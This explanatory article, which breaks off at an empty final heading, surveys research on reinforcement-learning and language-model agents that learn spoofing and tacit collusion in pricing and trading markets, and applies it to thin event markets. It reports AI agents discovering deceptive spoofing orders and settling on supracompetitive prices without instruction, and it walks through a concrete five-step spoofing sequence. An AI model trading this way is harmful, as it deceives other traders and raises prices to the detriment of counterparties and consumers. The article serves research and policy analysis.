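# Spoofing and tacit collusion learned by trading agents, and what they imply for language-model bots in thin event markets

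## What are spoofing, tacit collusion and an event market, and how does a program learn to trade?

Spoofing and tacit collusion are two ways of distorting market prices. A trader spoofs by placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade, usually to mislead others about supply or demand. Rivals collude tacitly when they restrain competition without an agreement or any communication, because each expects to be punished for competing harder. Both ideas were developed to describe human traders and firms, but programs that learn by trial and error to maximise profit can come to behave in much the same ways without being instructed to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, reported collusive behaviour in programs that set prices. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and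 Price Efficiency*, reported it in programs that trade on private information. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, reported that a stock-trading program discovered spoofing.

Bots built on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, now trade too, some of them on event markets, where a single contract may attract few traders. Whether they will pick up spoofing or tacit collusion there depends on how the market works and how the bots acquire habits.

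### An event contract and its order book

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. People trade these contracts on event markets, also called prediction markets, such as Kalshi and Polymarket. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) points out that the price can be read as a probability. A trader who pays 42 cents for a one-dollar contract breaks even on average if the event has a 42% chance of happening.

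For each contract the exchange keeps an order book, a list of the waiting offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks), with their prices and quantities. The sample book in Kalshi's *The Orderbook* has a highest bid of 71 cents, for 75,000 contracts, and a lowest ask of 74 cents, for 5,010. Here is an invented book for a much quieter contract:

| Side | Price | Contracts waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 46 cents | 200 |
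| Ask | 45 cents | 80 |
| Ask | 44 cents | 50 |
| Bid | 40 cents | 60 |
| Bid | 39 cents | 100 |
| Bid | 38 cents | 150 |

The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best ask, which is 4 cents here. The quantities are the book's depth. Someone who buys 100 contracts immediately gets 50 at 44 cents and 50 at 45, and the best ask rises by a cent. The same purchase would not move the price in Kalshi's sample book. A thin market, like the one in the table, has few traders and small waiting orders, so a modest order moves the price.

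The order with the best price trades first, and if prices are equal, the earliest order does. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes this rule and market making, a business that depends on it. A market maker offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the spread between the two prices when both offers trade.

An event contract has a YES side and a NO side, which together must be worth one dollar. A bid of 56 cents for NO is the same as an ask of 44 cents for YES, so the data feed documented in Kalshi's *Orderbook Responses* lists only bids. A trader can therefore create the appearance of heavy selling in YES by bidding for NO.

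### One spoofing sequence, step by step

Byrd describes spoofing as a sequence of five steps. Here is how they might play out in the thin book above, with made-up reactions from the other traders.

1. The trader buys the 50 contracts on offer at 44 cents, for 22 dollars. The best ask is now 45 cents.
2. The trader bids for 1,000 contracts at 39 cents, just under the best bid. Other people's bids for 160 contracts stand ahead in the queue, so this one is unlikely to trade soon.
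3. The trader waits. The book now holds bids for 1,310 contracts against asks for 280, where before the two sides were nearly equal. People and bots who take that imbalance for demand start buying. They clear out the 80 contracts at 45 cents, the seller at 46 withdraws to ask for more, and somebody bids 47 cents for 70 contracts.
4. The trader cancels the large bid and places it again at 46 cents, close behind the new best bid and still not first in line.
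5. The trader sells the 50 contracts at 47 cents, for 23.50 dollars, and cancels the large bid.

The gain is 1.50 dollars before fees, and it comes from whoever paid 47 cents because of demand that has just disappeared. Displaying the bid is risky, because it is binding until the spoofer withdraws it. If someone with fresh news had sold 500 contracts just before the last step, the bidder at 47 cents would have bought 70 and the spoofer would have had to buy the other 430 at 46 cents, for 197.80 dollars.

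No single order in the list is improper. Byrd shows this with two sequences of the same eight actions: one purchase at the market price, three bids below the best bid, one sale at the market price and three cancellations. If the sale comes while all three bids stand, spoofing is a likely explanation. If the purchase instead comes near the end, after the sale and just before the last cancellations, spoofing no longer explains the sequence, because the trader has displayed demand that would tend to raise the price and then bought.

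Honest market makers also cancel orders all day, for instance when news makes their prices out of date. US law distinguishes spoofing by its intent, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", which a federal appeals court quoted in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017). Intent is hard to ascribe to a program. If a program produces the same sequence of orders as a spoofer and nobody has established an intent behind it, it is more accurate to call the sequence a spoofing-like pattern.

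### Tacit collusion, and what an index can measure

Firms that meet and fix a price form an explicit cartel. In tacit collusion, firms coordinate prices without communicating. The difference matters legally because competition law mostly targets agreements, and such coordination is generally lawful, according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025).

To measure how far a market has drifted towards a cartel, economists fix two reference points. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, a set of strategies from which no one gains by changing their own alone. The cartel benchmark is what the same rivals would do if one owner ran them all for the largest joint profit. A collusion index places the outcome between the two:

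collusion index = (outcome − competitive benchmark) ÷ (cartel benchmark − competitive benchmark)

It equals 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at the cartel's. Anything above 0 is supracompetitive.

In the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) rebuilds that market and puts the competitive price at about 1.473 and the monopoly price at about 1.925. If both firms charge 1.81, the index is (1.81 − 1.473) ÷ (1.925 − 1.473), or 0.75. Calvano and colleagues compute their index from profits instead, which gives 0.92 for the same prices because profit hardly changes near its peak. Indices from two studies are therefore comparable only if they measure the same quantity. Small positive values can also result from the set-up. When firms must choose from a fixed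 grid of prices and the nearest available price is just above the competitive one, the profit index at that price is already about 0.12.

Traders restrain competition by limiting how much they trade. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains why this pays off for speculators who have the same private information about an asset. When any of them trades heavily on it, the price moves against them all, so a cartel would trade less and earn more. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses a market of this type. With two informed traders, each one's competitive order is 0.71 units for every unit of value the information reveals, and the cartel order is 0.53. If both order 0.62, the index is 0.5. Collusion lowers the quantity here, but the formula needs no adjustment because both differences are negative.

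An index measures an outcome, but most economists define collusion by what would happen if one firm cut its price. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and one cuts to 1.63, the example Tran and Yu use. Under the demand formula of Calvano and colleagues, each firm earns about 0.328 per period before the cut. The firm that cuts earns 0.367 in the first period because customers switch to it. If the other firm then matches the cut, both earn 0.283 per period for as long as the low price lasts. The first firm gains 0.039 from the cut but loses 0.045 in even one period at the matched price, so cutting is unprofitable. If the other firm would instead stay at 1.81, cutting is profitable in every period, and the high price lasts only because neither firm has tried it.

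Tran and Yu call the difference between these two cases enforcement, meaning a response by rivals that makes deviating unprofitable. They require evidence that the deviation loses money and that the rival reacts more strongly than it would if it considered only its current profit. The comparison matters because even a firm that considers only current profit reacts to a price cut. In their pricing market, such a firm lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 of a rival's cut, while a firm that matches the cut lowers its price by the full amount. A response can count as enforcement whether it comes from a plan or from a crude rule such as copying the last price.

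Pricing programs can reach a high price index without enforcement. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs and found a mean index of 0.668. They then froze each program and found that the best possible deviation against it raised profit by 17.5% on average. Dou and colleagues likewise trace supracompetitive trading profits to punishment in some markets and to a bias in learning in others. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use "algorithmic collusion" more broadly, for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without a human having designed them to, so a finding of collusion in that sense does not establish enforcement.

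### How a program learns from rewards

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program tries actions, receives rewards and learns to favor the actions that earn more reward. The designer decides what the program can observe (the state), what it can do (the actions) and what counts as success (the reward). In Byrd's stock-trading learner, the state is a handful of yes-or-no facts: whether it holds shares, whether it has unfilled orders and whether selling now would meet its profit target. Its actions include buying at once, bidding a little below the market, selling, cancelling and doing nothing. The reward is the dollar gain or loss on each completed trade, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. No part of this design explicitly represents, rewards or penalizes deception.

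Q-learning is the form of RL behind most of the experiments on collusion. The program keeps a table with one cell for every combination of state and action, and each cell holds an estimate Q of the long-run reward from taking that action in that state. After each step it revises the cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [ π + δ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state the program was in, a is the action it took, π is the reward it received, and s′ is the state it reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the table for any action a′ available in s′. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts relative to present reward. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the old estimate.

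Suppose a trading program holds 50 contracts, has no orders in the book, and has an estimate of 0.20 dollars for the action "place large bids below the best bid". It places the bids, pays 0.02 dollars in message charges and earns nothing. The price then rises, and the best action in the new state is selling, with an estimate of 1.50 dollars. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, values that Calvano and colleagues also use, the term in brackets is −0.02 + 0.95 × 1.50 = 1.405. The new estimate for placing the bids is 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 1.405, or about 0.38 dollars. It nearly doubled, even though the bids themselves lost money, because the estimate for selling in the next state was high. If the estimate for "do nothing" in the starting state is 0.30 dollars, placing the bids is now the preferred action there.

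A program that always took the action with the highest estimate would never learn about the others, so the designer makes it experiment. Usually, it picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. Calvano and colleagues let ε shrink over time. In their main setting, a program still chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. It needs that many periods because each update changes only one cell in its table of estimates, and even for a two-firm market with 15 possible prices and a memory of one period, the table has 3,375 cells.

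Because the program updates one cell at a time, an action it has stopped choosing keeps its last estimate once exploration has faded, even if a run of bad luck produced that estimate. Q-learning has been proven to find the best policy for a lone learner in a stable environment, given enough exploration. The proof does not apply to several learners in one market, because each is part of the others' environment and keeps changing.

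### Where a language-model bot gets its trading habits

A language model starts with what it learned from a large amount of text, rather than with an arbitrary table, and it can learn more from its prompt or from further training. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, distinguishes these ways of learning by how long the change lasts and what feedback drives it. A bot's trading habits can come from pretraining, the history in its prompt, RL on its profits, or a combination of these.

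Pretraining is the initial training on a very large body of text, which includes what people have written about markets and price wars. Fish and colleagues stress that this lets a model set prices straight away, without the long trial and error that Q-learning needs. Their pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, partly because of a concern about price wars that appeared in their written reasoning. The researchers say it is an open question what in the training text produced that concern. Work outside finance makes it plausible that such text can matter. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites a finding by Tice and colleagues that pretraining on documents about well-behaved or misbehaving AI systems changes how a model acts, even after later training.

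A prompted agent acts on instructions and recent history, with no further training on the task. The language-model traders in *Prediction Arena* (2026) are prompted agents: each managed 10,000 dollars on Kalshi under instructions to maximise profit, either by betting on outcomes or by market making. Tran and Yu's prompted traders see the last 30 periods and a note they wrote to themselves. Models may not learn from the rewards in such a record. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, argue that the record can act as a small-scale substitute for RL, because a model's answers improved as its past answers and their scores accumulated in the prompt. But Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, found nearly the same improvement across six models and four benchmarks when they reversed, randomised or removed the scores. If that holds for trading,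 a prompted bot may keep repeating a pattern of orders because the pattern fills its prompt, whether or not it made money. The instructions also affect what an agent does. Fish and colleagues got higher prices from a prompt that repeated the goal of long-term profit than from one that mentioned selling more by charging less.

RL on profits changes the model's weights, so the habit remains even without the history in the prompt. Tran and Yu trained small models this way. The model plays eight sessions that share the same random events, and each action gets credit for the profit from its own period plus discounted profit from later periods. Training then makes actions more likely if they earned more credit than the average across the eight sessions. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also applied RL to a language model, using more than 2,100 settled questions from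 Polymarket, but rewarded accurate forecasts. A model trained like that places no orders during training, so it has no chance to learn that a misleading order can be profitable.

According to *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), developers can't train bots on profits at a large scale in a live event market, because every experiment costs real money and the contract settles within days. A developer who wants a profit-trained bot will probably have to train it in a simulated market, and the bot will then use on the real order book whatever behavior was profitable against its simulated rivals.

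## How do Q-learning sellers come to charge more than the competitive price?

The best-studied counterpart to the trading habits that programs learn in simulated markets is the behavior of sellers who set prices. Calvano and colleagues built the standard experiment, and most of the later debate is about how to interpret it.

### The market and what the programs learned

The two firms, whose products cost 1 to make, set new prices at the same moment in every period. Customers buy from firm 1, from firm 2 or not at all. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

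q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 2 stands for the quality of the products. The 0.25 governs how readily customers switch when prices differ (a smaller number makes them switch more), and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing. Each firm earns 0.223 per period if both charge the competitive price of 1.473, and 0.338 if both charge the monopoly price of 1.925.

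The programs choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Two of these are just below the competitive price and two are just above the monopoly price. Before choosing, a program observes only the pair of prices from the previous period, so its table has 225 rows, one for each possible pair. Each cell starts at the long-run profit its price would earn against a rival that picks prices at random.

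In period t, a program picks a random price with probability e^(−βt), so it explores less over time. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of 100 values of β and 100 learning rates. They counted a session as converged once neither program's preferred price had changed in any row for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions converged, taking from 400,000 to several million periods.

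By then the profit index averaged between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the combination. In the most closely examined setting, with a learning rate of 0.15 and β of 4 × 10⁻⁶, it averaged 0.85. In 28% of sessions both programs settled on the same constant price, in 37% they settled on constant but different prices, and in the rest prices cycled, usually over two periods.

Two variations suggest that the possibility of retaliation matters. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that none could react to a price cut, the index was only slightly higher than the coarse price grid alone would produce. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, the index fell to 0.16.

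### The forced price cut

To find out why neither firm undercuts the other, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled on their strategies, then made one cut its price for a single period to the level that would earn the most against the rival's current price. Both programs then returned to their learned strategies. The rival lowered its price in response, and prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The cut lost money in more than 95% of cases.

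In sessions where both firms had been charging 1.78, when one firm cut its price, the rival lowered its own by about 13% on average, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. The firm that cut first lost 3 to 4% of its discounted profit.

This response could be punishment or the ordinary reaction of a firm that considers only its current profit. Pricing lower than such a firm would reduces profit at first and, as Dorner (2021) argues in *Algorithmic collusion*, makes sense only as part of a longer plan. By the demand formula above, a firm whose rival charges 1.74 earns the most in the current period at about 1.59, so responding with 1.54 gives up some profit. If the rival has cut its price to 1.43, the most profitable reply is about 1.46, so 1.54 is gentler than plain competition would be. The learned response is therefore harsh towards small cuts and mild towards large ones, though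 it makes both unprofitable.

### How a table comes to hold a punishment

A table with 225 rows is hard to read. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, shrank the game to two prices, the monopoly price (high) and the competitive price (low). One firm's profit per period is then:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges high | 0.338 | 0.118 |
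| Firm charges low | 0.368 | 0.223 |

A firm earns more by charging the low price whatever its rival does, yet both firms earn more when both charge the high price than when both charge the low one. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A program that remembers one period needs table rows only for "both high", "both low" and the two cases in which prices differed. Such a program learns to punish a low price roughly as follows.

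1. At first both programs choose at random. Against a random rival, high earns 0.228 on average and low earns 0.295, and the last period's prices make no difference to that. Both programs come to prefer low in every row.
2. Exploration fades. While the rival is still choosing at random most of the time, restraint cannot pay, because the rival's next price does not depend on anything the firm does. den Boer and colleagues calculate that no equilibrium with high prices exists until the exploration rate drops below about 52%. One in which high prices survive an occasional cut needs a rate below 29%.
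3. Both programs happen to experiment with high in the same period, which takes them to the "both high" row. If both then try high again, each earns 0.338 and raises its estimate for high in that row. If only one does, it earns 0.118 and its estimate falls. The two programs have to start preferring high at nearly the same time, or the one that gets there first is undercut and goes back to low.
4. If they manage it, both keep charging high, and the estimate for doing so climbs towards 0.3375 ÷ 0.05, or 6.75.
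5. Sooner or later one program experiments with a cut. It earns 0.368, and the next period finds both programs in a row where prices differed. There they still prefer low, as they have since the first step, so both charge low and earn 0.223. The program that cut now has a lower estimate for cutting, because the update rule adds the discounted value of the row it landed in.

If both programs have also come to prefer high in the "both low" row, prices recover one period later. Game theorists call this strategy win-stay, lose-shift. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no more exploration, its table settles at these values:

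| Prices in the last period | Value of charging high | Value of charging low |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 6.750 | 6.672 |
| One high, one low | 6.422 | 6.635 |
| Both low | 6.750 | 6.672 |

The 6.672 in the top row is the value of undercutting. It combines an immediate 0.368 with 0.95 × 6.635 for what follows. If the rival never reacted, undercutting would bring in 0.368 every period and be worth 7.36, so the program would choose it. The deterrent is therefore a difference of 0.078 between two numbers, and no cell represents a threat or an agreement. This deterrent depends on a preference for low prices left over from the early, competitive phase of training.

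Den Boer and colleagues found that only 41% of 1,000 simulated pairs ended in win-stay, lose-shift. Another 2.4% ended in the harsher grim trigger, in which a single price cut leaves both firms at the low price for good, and 3.6% always charged the low price. The remaining 53% stopped at pairs of strategies that were not an equilibrium. Yet by the end both firms were charging the high price about 75% of the time, so punishment in equilibrium accounts for only part of the high prices.

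Punishment can also arise when firms take turns setting prices. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, let two sellers of an identical product alternate, each seeing only the other's current price. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive level, and in 241 of those 667, profits reached the joint maximum. When Klein forced a price cut in those 241 runs, prices spiralled down for a few periods and then jumped back. With 25 possible prices, almost no run reached an equilibrium. The sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumped back to a higher price, which let the other profit. Within a run, it was always the same seller that raised its price first. Average profits were still above the competitive benchmark.

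### Collusion, or a by-product of learning?

den Boer and colleagues object that the forced price cut can mislead. They construct a pair of strategies for the two-price game in which firm A's cut is followed by one period of low prices on both sides and a return to high, at a loss to A. It looks like punishment. But A's own strategy never responds when B cuts, so B could undercut for ever and earn 0.368 in every period. The example proves that the price pattern alone does not establish an equilibrium. It would not have survived a second test, though: a forced cut by B would have been profitable.

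As further evidence, Calvano and colleagues calculated the best reply to the rival's final strategy in each session. In the main setting, both programs were playing a best reply in about half the sessions, and on average they gave up only 0.2% of their long-run profit by not always playing one. By contrast, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a seller that deviated optimally could gain 17.5% against their programs. Whether high prices come with deterrence evidently depends on how the programs were trained, and Tran and Yu's later audit of enforcement starts from that problem.

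Asker, Fershtman and Pakes changed what the programs learn from each period. An ordinary Q-learner updates only its estimate for the price it charged. Their version also calculates what every other price would have earned and updates those estimates. Den Boer and colleagues report that this small addition led to competitive prices.

Banchio and Mantegazza explain why the addition should matter through a mechanism they call spontaneous coupling. It can be seen in the two-price game with programs that have no memory and so cannot punish. Suppose both have charged the low price for a while. Each program's estimate for the low price falls below its old estimate for the high price, and because the two have had the same experience, they switch at about the same time. Both now earn 0.338, and each raises its estimate for the high price. When one tries the low price again, the other does badly and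 soon follows, and the cycle restarts. Each program attributes to its own price a gain that came from both prices moving together. A program that also computed the profit from the untried price would avoid this mistake, because its calculation would show that the low price would have earned 0.368 while the other program charged the high price.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, replied that Asker and co-authors had studied programs that explore mechanically rather than at random. Such programs start with estimates that are far too high, so each price they try earns less than estimated and they move on to the next. With random exploration, they maintain, programs that update only the estimate for the price they charged do learn genuinely collusive strategies. Their original experiment gives this some support. If coupling had been the main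 cause of the high prices there, programs without memory should have charged high prices too, and they barely did. But Klein notes that earlier work by Waltman and Kaymak found profits above the competitive level even among Q-learners without memory, so spurious cases exist. Bad luck can also make a program permanently abandon a good action, an over-pruning bias that matters more in trading than in pricing.

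A firm might not choose Q-learning in the first place. den Boer and colleagues tested it against Exp3, a standard method that keeps a running score for each price, ignores the rival's prices and picks high-scoring prices more often. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners each reached an index of 0.49, counting all discounted profit from the first period on. A firm that switched to Exp3 raised its own index to 0.62 and lowered the remaining Q-learner's to 0.26, so a rational firm would switch.

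The simulations also tend to give both firms the same program with the same settings. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports that when the agents start from different initial tables, it is difficult to get outcomes in which all of them earn more than the competitive profit. Firms could match their agents by buying the same pretrained program or agreeing on settings, but the paper cites a US Federal Trade Commission brief arguing that existing law already covers both. Den Boer and colleagues go further in the 2026 *Management Science* version of *Artificial Collusion*, suggesting that so much synchronisation would itself require an explicit cartel.

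Klein's results were similar when the two sellers had different learning rates, so they are less sensitive to at least that setting. The evidence on what the frozen strategies contain favours Calvano and colleagues for many of their sessions, though not all. Their critics have the stronger case on whether independent firms would end up with such strategies.

### How long it takes

Calvano and colleagues report that learning took an average of 850,000 periods to converge in a mid-range setting with faster-fading exploration. *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning* calculates that this would take more than three years at 30 price changes an hour, the most that Amazon's interface for sellers allows. At one change an hour, it would take 97 years.

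den Boer and colleagues add that a firm with a discount factor of 0.95 should not care about profits so far ahead. Everything after period 165 contributes less than 0.1% of the total, and during those 165 periods the programs still choose at random almost every time. They do earn more than the competitive profit from the start, but only because most of the 15 prices on offer lie above the competitive one.

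This argument takes the discount factor literally. If each period is an hour, a factor of 0.95 makes a dollar earned next week worth about a fiftieth of a cent today. A realistic factor for such frequent pricing would be very close to 1, so later profits would matter. But den Boer and colleagues found that Q-learning works poorly with such values. In the two-price game, the share of collusive equilibria fell towards zero as the factor approached 1.

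Firms could also train their programs offline, before using them. Calvano and colleagues tested how well the learning carries over by pairing converged programs with new rivals. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, which means the programs had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular rival. It then recovered to a somewhat lower level than before, in less than a tenth of the original training time. Den Boer and colleagues think this shows little, since a firm training offline would not know how its real customers respond to prices.

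Newer methods learn much faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested soft actor-critic in the same two-firm market. This method replaces the table with neural networks, so one observation also shifts the estimates for nearby prices, and it experiments more when it is less certain. It also maximises average profit, which avoids the problem with discount factors. After 50,000 periods, about six years of hourly prices, a forced price cut was unprofitable in 36% of the cases tested.

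The faster learning came with less collusion. The mean index was about 0.30, lower than the 0.40 that two firms would reach by choosing prices at random from the same range. The 36% is also not by itself a sign of learned punishment, because the share of unprofitable cuts was 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were close to competitive. Other results support Frick: prices fell and then recovered after cuts in the successful cases, and profitable cuts rarely gained more than 1%.

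Frick also mentions a test of proximal policy optimisation, a method related to those that developers use to fine-tune language models. The two programs passed an index of 0.80 in around 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices. Each charged high prices regardless of what the other did, so a competitor could have exploited them freely, but neither had learned to do so.

### More sellers and changing demand

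Adding sellers weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the index fell from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Part of the drop occurs because the table each firm has to learn grows from 3,375 cells to about 50,000 and then to over 750,000, while the amount of exploration stays the same. With more exploration, the index for three firms rose to close to 0.75.

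Random changes in demand that the programs could not observe lowered the index to 0.80 when they were small and 0.70 when they were larger. The index fell further, to below 0.60, when another firm entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. Fewer than one session in ten then reached an equilibrium, and punishments became so mild that cutting the price was often profitable.

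Programs that can observe demand can adjust their prices to it. Theory predicts that a cartel is most fragile in a boom, when undercutting wins the most customers, and that impatient members must then lower their prices to sustain the cartel. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports that Q-learners with a low discount factor followed this pattern, cutting prices in booms and raising them in downturns. The pattern depended on the programs' memory of past prices.

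### Hiding or disclosing information

Because this collusion depends on memory, limiting programs' access to price data might prevent it. Calvano and colleagues note that a seller on Amazon can easily look up any product's current and past prices, and a program without such data cannot detect a rival's price cut in order to punish it. Klein suggests preventing collusion in the turn-taking market either by forbidding programs to use competitors' prices or by making all firms update their prices at the same moment without access to past prices.

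Neither is a safe general rule. Klein also reviews research on simpler programs that ignore competitors and only estimate how demand responds to their own price. These programs can end up charging high prices because they underestimate how easily customers switch, or because their price experiments start to move together.

The work on untried actions suggests that marketplaces should disclose more. If programs overcharge because they never learn what a lower price would have earned, a marketplace could tell them after each period. Banchio and Mantegazza propose this kind of feedback to make markets robust to learning programs. It can conflict with the remedy of hiding rivals' prices, because a firm often needs a rival's price to calculate the profit it missed, and needs the same information to detect and punish a price cut. Which policy lowers prices would depend on whether the programs in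 a given market are punishing each other or merely learning badly.

A marketplace can also change how profitable undercutting is. Klein describes simulations by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest in which a platform displayed sellers prominently for longer if their prices seemed to depart from collusion. Competition among Q-learners increased, and both customers and the platform gained in their model.

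### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarce because firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations from 2016 to 2019. They did not know which stations had bought pricing software, so they inferred the date of adoption from changes in how a station set its prices. They also corrected for stations choosing whether to adopt it, since adopters may already differ from other stations in ways that affect their margins.

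Margins rose in markets with more than one station, most clearly where two competitors had both adopted the software. Klein, summarising the 2020 draft, gives an average increase of 28% for such pairs, and Frick puts it at almost a third. When only one competitor adopted it, margins did not change significantly. This contrast is the most telling part of the study because software that only predicted demand better or saved labour should help a station whether or not its neighbour had it.

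The increase came gradually, over a couple of years. This fits programs that need time to learn, but Frick points out that human managers in another petrol market took about as long to coordinate. The increase was also too fast for the Q-learners in the simulations, because German stations changed prices about once an hour, and at that pace a million periods would last 114 years.

Assad and co-authors could not see how the software set prices, so their data cannot show whether it learned by trial and error, followed a fixed rule such as matching the nearest competitor, or reacted so quickly that people at the stations gave up on price cuts. Any of these could raise margins where both neighbouring stations had adopted the software. Telling them apart would require a test like the forced price cut, run on the stations' own programs.

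## Do Q-learning traders who share private information learn to hold back?

Traders who share private information about an asset can collude by placing smaller orders. Unlike the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study, they cannot see what their rivals have done. They see only the price, which also moves when uninformed people trade. Whether programs can learn to hold back together therefore depends a good deal on how clearly the price reveals their rivals' orders.

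### Two informed traders in a Kyle market

Economists usually study this problem with a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. An asset has a value that varies around a known average. Informed traders know the value before they trade. Noise traders do not, and they buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sees only the sum of all the orders, takes the other side and sets the price:

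price = average value + λ × (informed orders + noise orders)

λ is the price impact of an order. In Kyle's version, the market maker sets the price at the best estimate of the value, given the total order flow. A large total may reflect good news or noise, so the price moves only part of the way towards the value.

Write s for the surprise, the difference between the value and its average, and x₁ and x₂ for the orders of two informed traders. Noise orders average zero, so the first trader expects to earn

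(s − λ(x₁ + x₂)) × x₁

This is largest when x₁ = (s − λx₂) ÷ 2λ. If both traders choose their orders this way, each orders s ÷ 3λ, which is the Nash equilibrium. A cartel would order s ÷ 2λ in total, or s ÷ 4λ each. Dou and colleagues use these two formulas as benchmarks.

If the value and the noise orders both have a variance of 1, the market maker's best estimate implies a λ of √2 ÷ 3, or about 0.471. Holding λ there gives these results for a surprise of 1:

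| | Order | Share of the surprise that reaches the price | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71 each | 2/3 | 0.236 each |
| Both follow the cartel | 0.53 each | 1/2 | 0.265 each |
| One cheats on the cartel | 0.80 and 0.53 | 5/8 | 0.298 for the cheat, 0.199 for the other |

The cartel profit is 9/8 of the competitive profit, so collusion can add at most 12.5%. The gain would shrink to about 6% if the market maker knew that the informed traders were holding back, because it would then infer more news from each order and raise λ to 0.5.

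### How patient the two traders must be

Suppose for now that the traders can see each other's orders. Each places the cartel order until one of them orders more, and from then on both place the competitive order. Cheating earns a trader an extra 0.033 once and costs it 0.029 in every later period.

The exact profits are 9/64 for the cheat, 1/8 in the cartel and 1/9 in competition, all divided by λ. Price impact therefore cancels out. With a discount factor of δ, cheating does not pay if

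1/64 ≤ (1/72) × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

That threshold applies to a surprise of typical size. The gain from cheating grows with the square of the current surprise, while the later losses depend on the average surprise, so a trader who sees a surprise twice the typical size needs a δ of about 0.82 to resist cheating.

Partial restraint is much easier to sustain. If both traders order 0.62, halfway between the benchmarks, the threshold for δ falls to 3/11, or about 0.27. A short punishment can also be enough. One period of competitive trading can never sustain the full cartel, because a trader loses less from it than they gain by cheating, but it can sustain the halfway point for any δ above 0.375. We should therefore expect learners whose punishments last only a period or two to hold back partway.

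### The learning traders

Dou and colleagues let the informed traders meet repeatedly. In each period they trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, and everyone learns its value at the end of the period. The model also has investors who ignore news and buy when the price is below the asset's average value and sell when it is above, as a retail investor who follows price charts might. Their net demand is −ξ × (price − average value), so a larger ξ means these investors have a stronger presence in the market.

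The market maker in this version tries to avoid both holding inventory and mispricing the asset. In the main setting, ξ is 500, and the market maker can pass nearly every order on to the investors who ignore news. Price impact then stays very close to 1/500, or 0.002, whatever the informed traders do. The price also stops well short of the best estimate of the asset's value, so price efficiency is low. As ξ approaches zero, the market maker can no longer use the price to shed inventory and returns to Kyle's rule.

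Two Q-learners replace the informed traders. In each period, each Q-learner observes the last price, the last value and the current value, then picks one of 15 orders, ranging from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one. With 31 possible prices and 10 possible values, its table has 3,100 rows and 46,500 cells. The discount factor is 0.95 and the learning rate is 0.01. Exploration fades so slowly that each Q-learner tries each order more than a million times at random. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session once no preferred order had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

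When the noise orders had a standard deviation of 0.1, the collusion index, which is computed from profits, averaged about 0.75. That meant profits roughly 10% above the competitive level. Measured by orders, the same outcome is only 0.5, halfway between the competitive and fully collusive levels.

The short menu of orders also inflates the index. By the formulas above, two traders who picked from those 15 orders at random would score about 0.68. The level of the index is therefore weak evidence that the programs learned anything, and evidence of learned collusion has to come from how they respond to each other.

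When informed traders hold back, the market works less well for everyone else. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness by the ratio of the variance of informed orders to the variance of noise orders. In the worked example, this ratio is 2 in competition and about 1.1 under the cartel, and the part of the surprise missing from the price grows from a third to a half. They measure liquidity by how little a noise order changes the market maker's inventory. In their simulations, more collusion went with lower informativeness, lower liquidity and more mispricing, whichever mechanism produced the collusion.

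### Punishing a suspicious price

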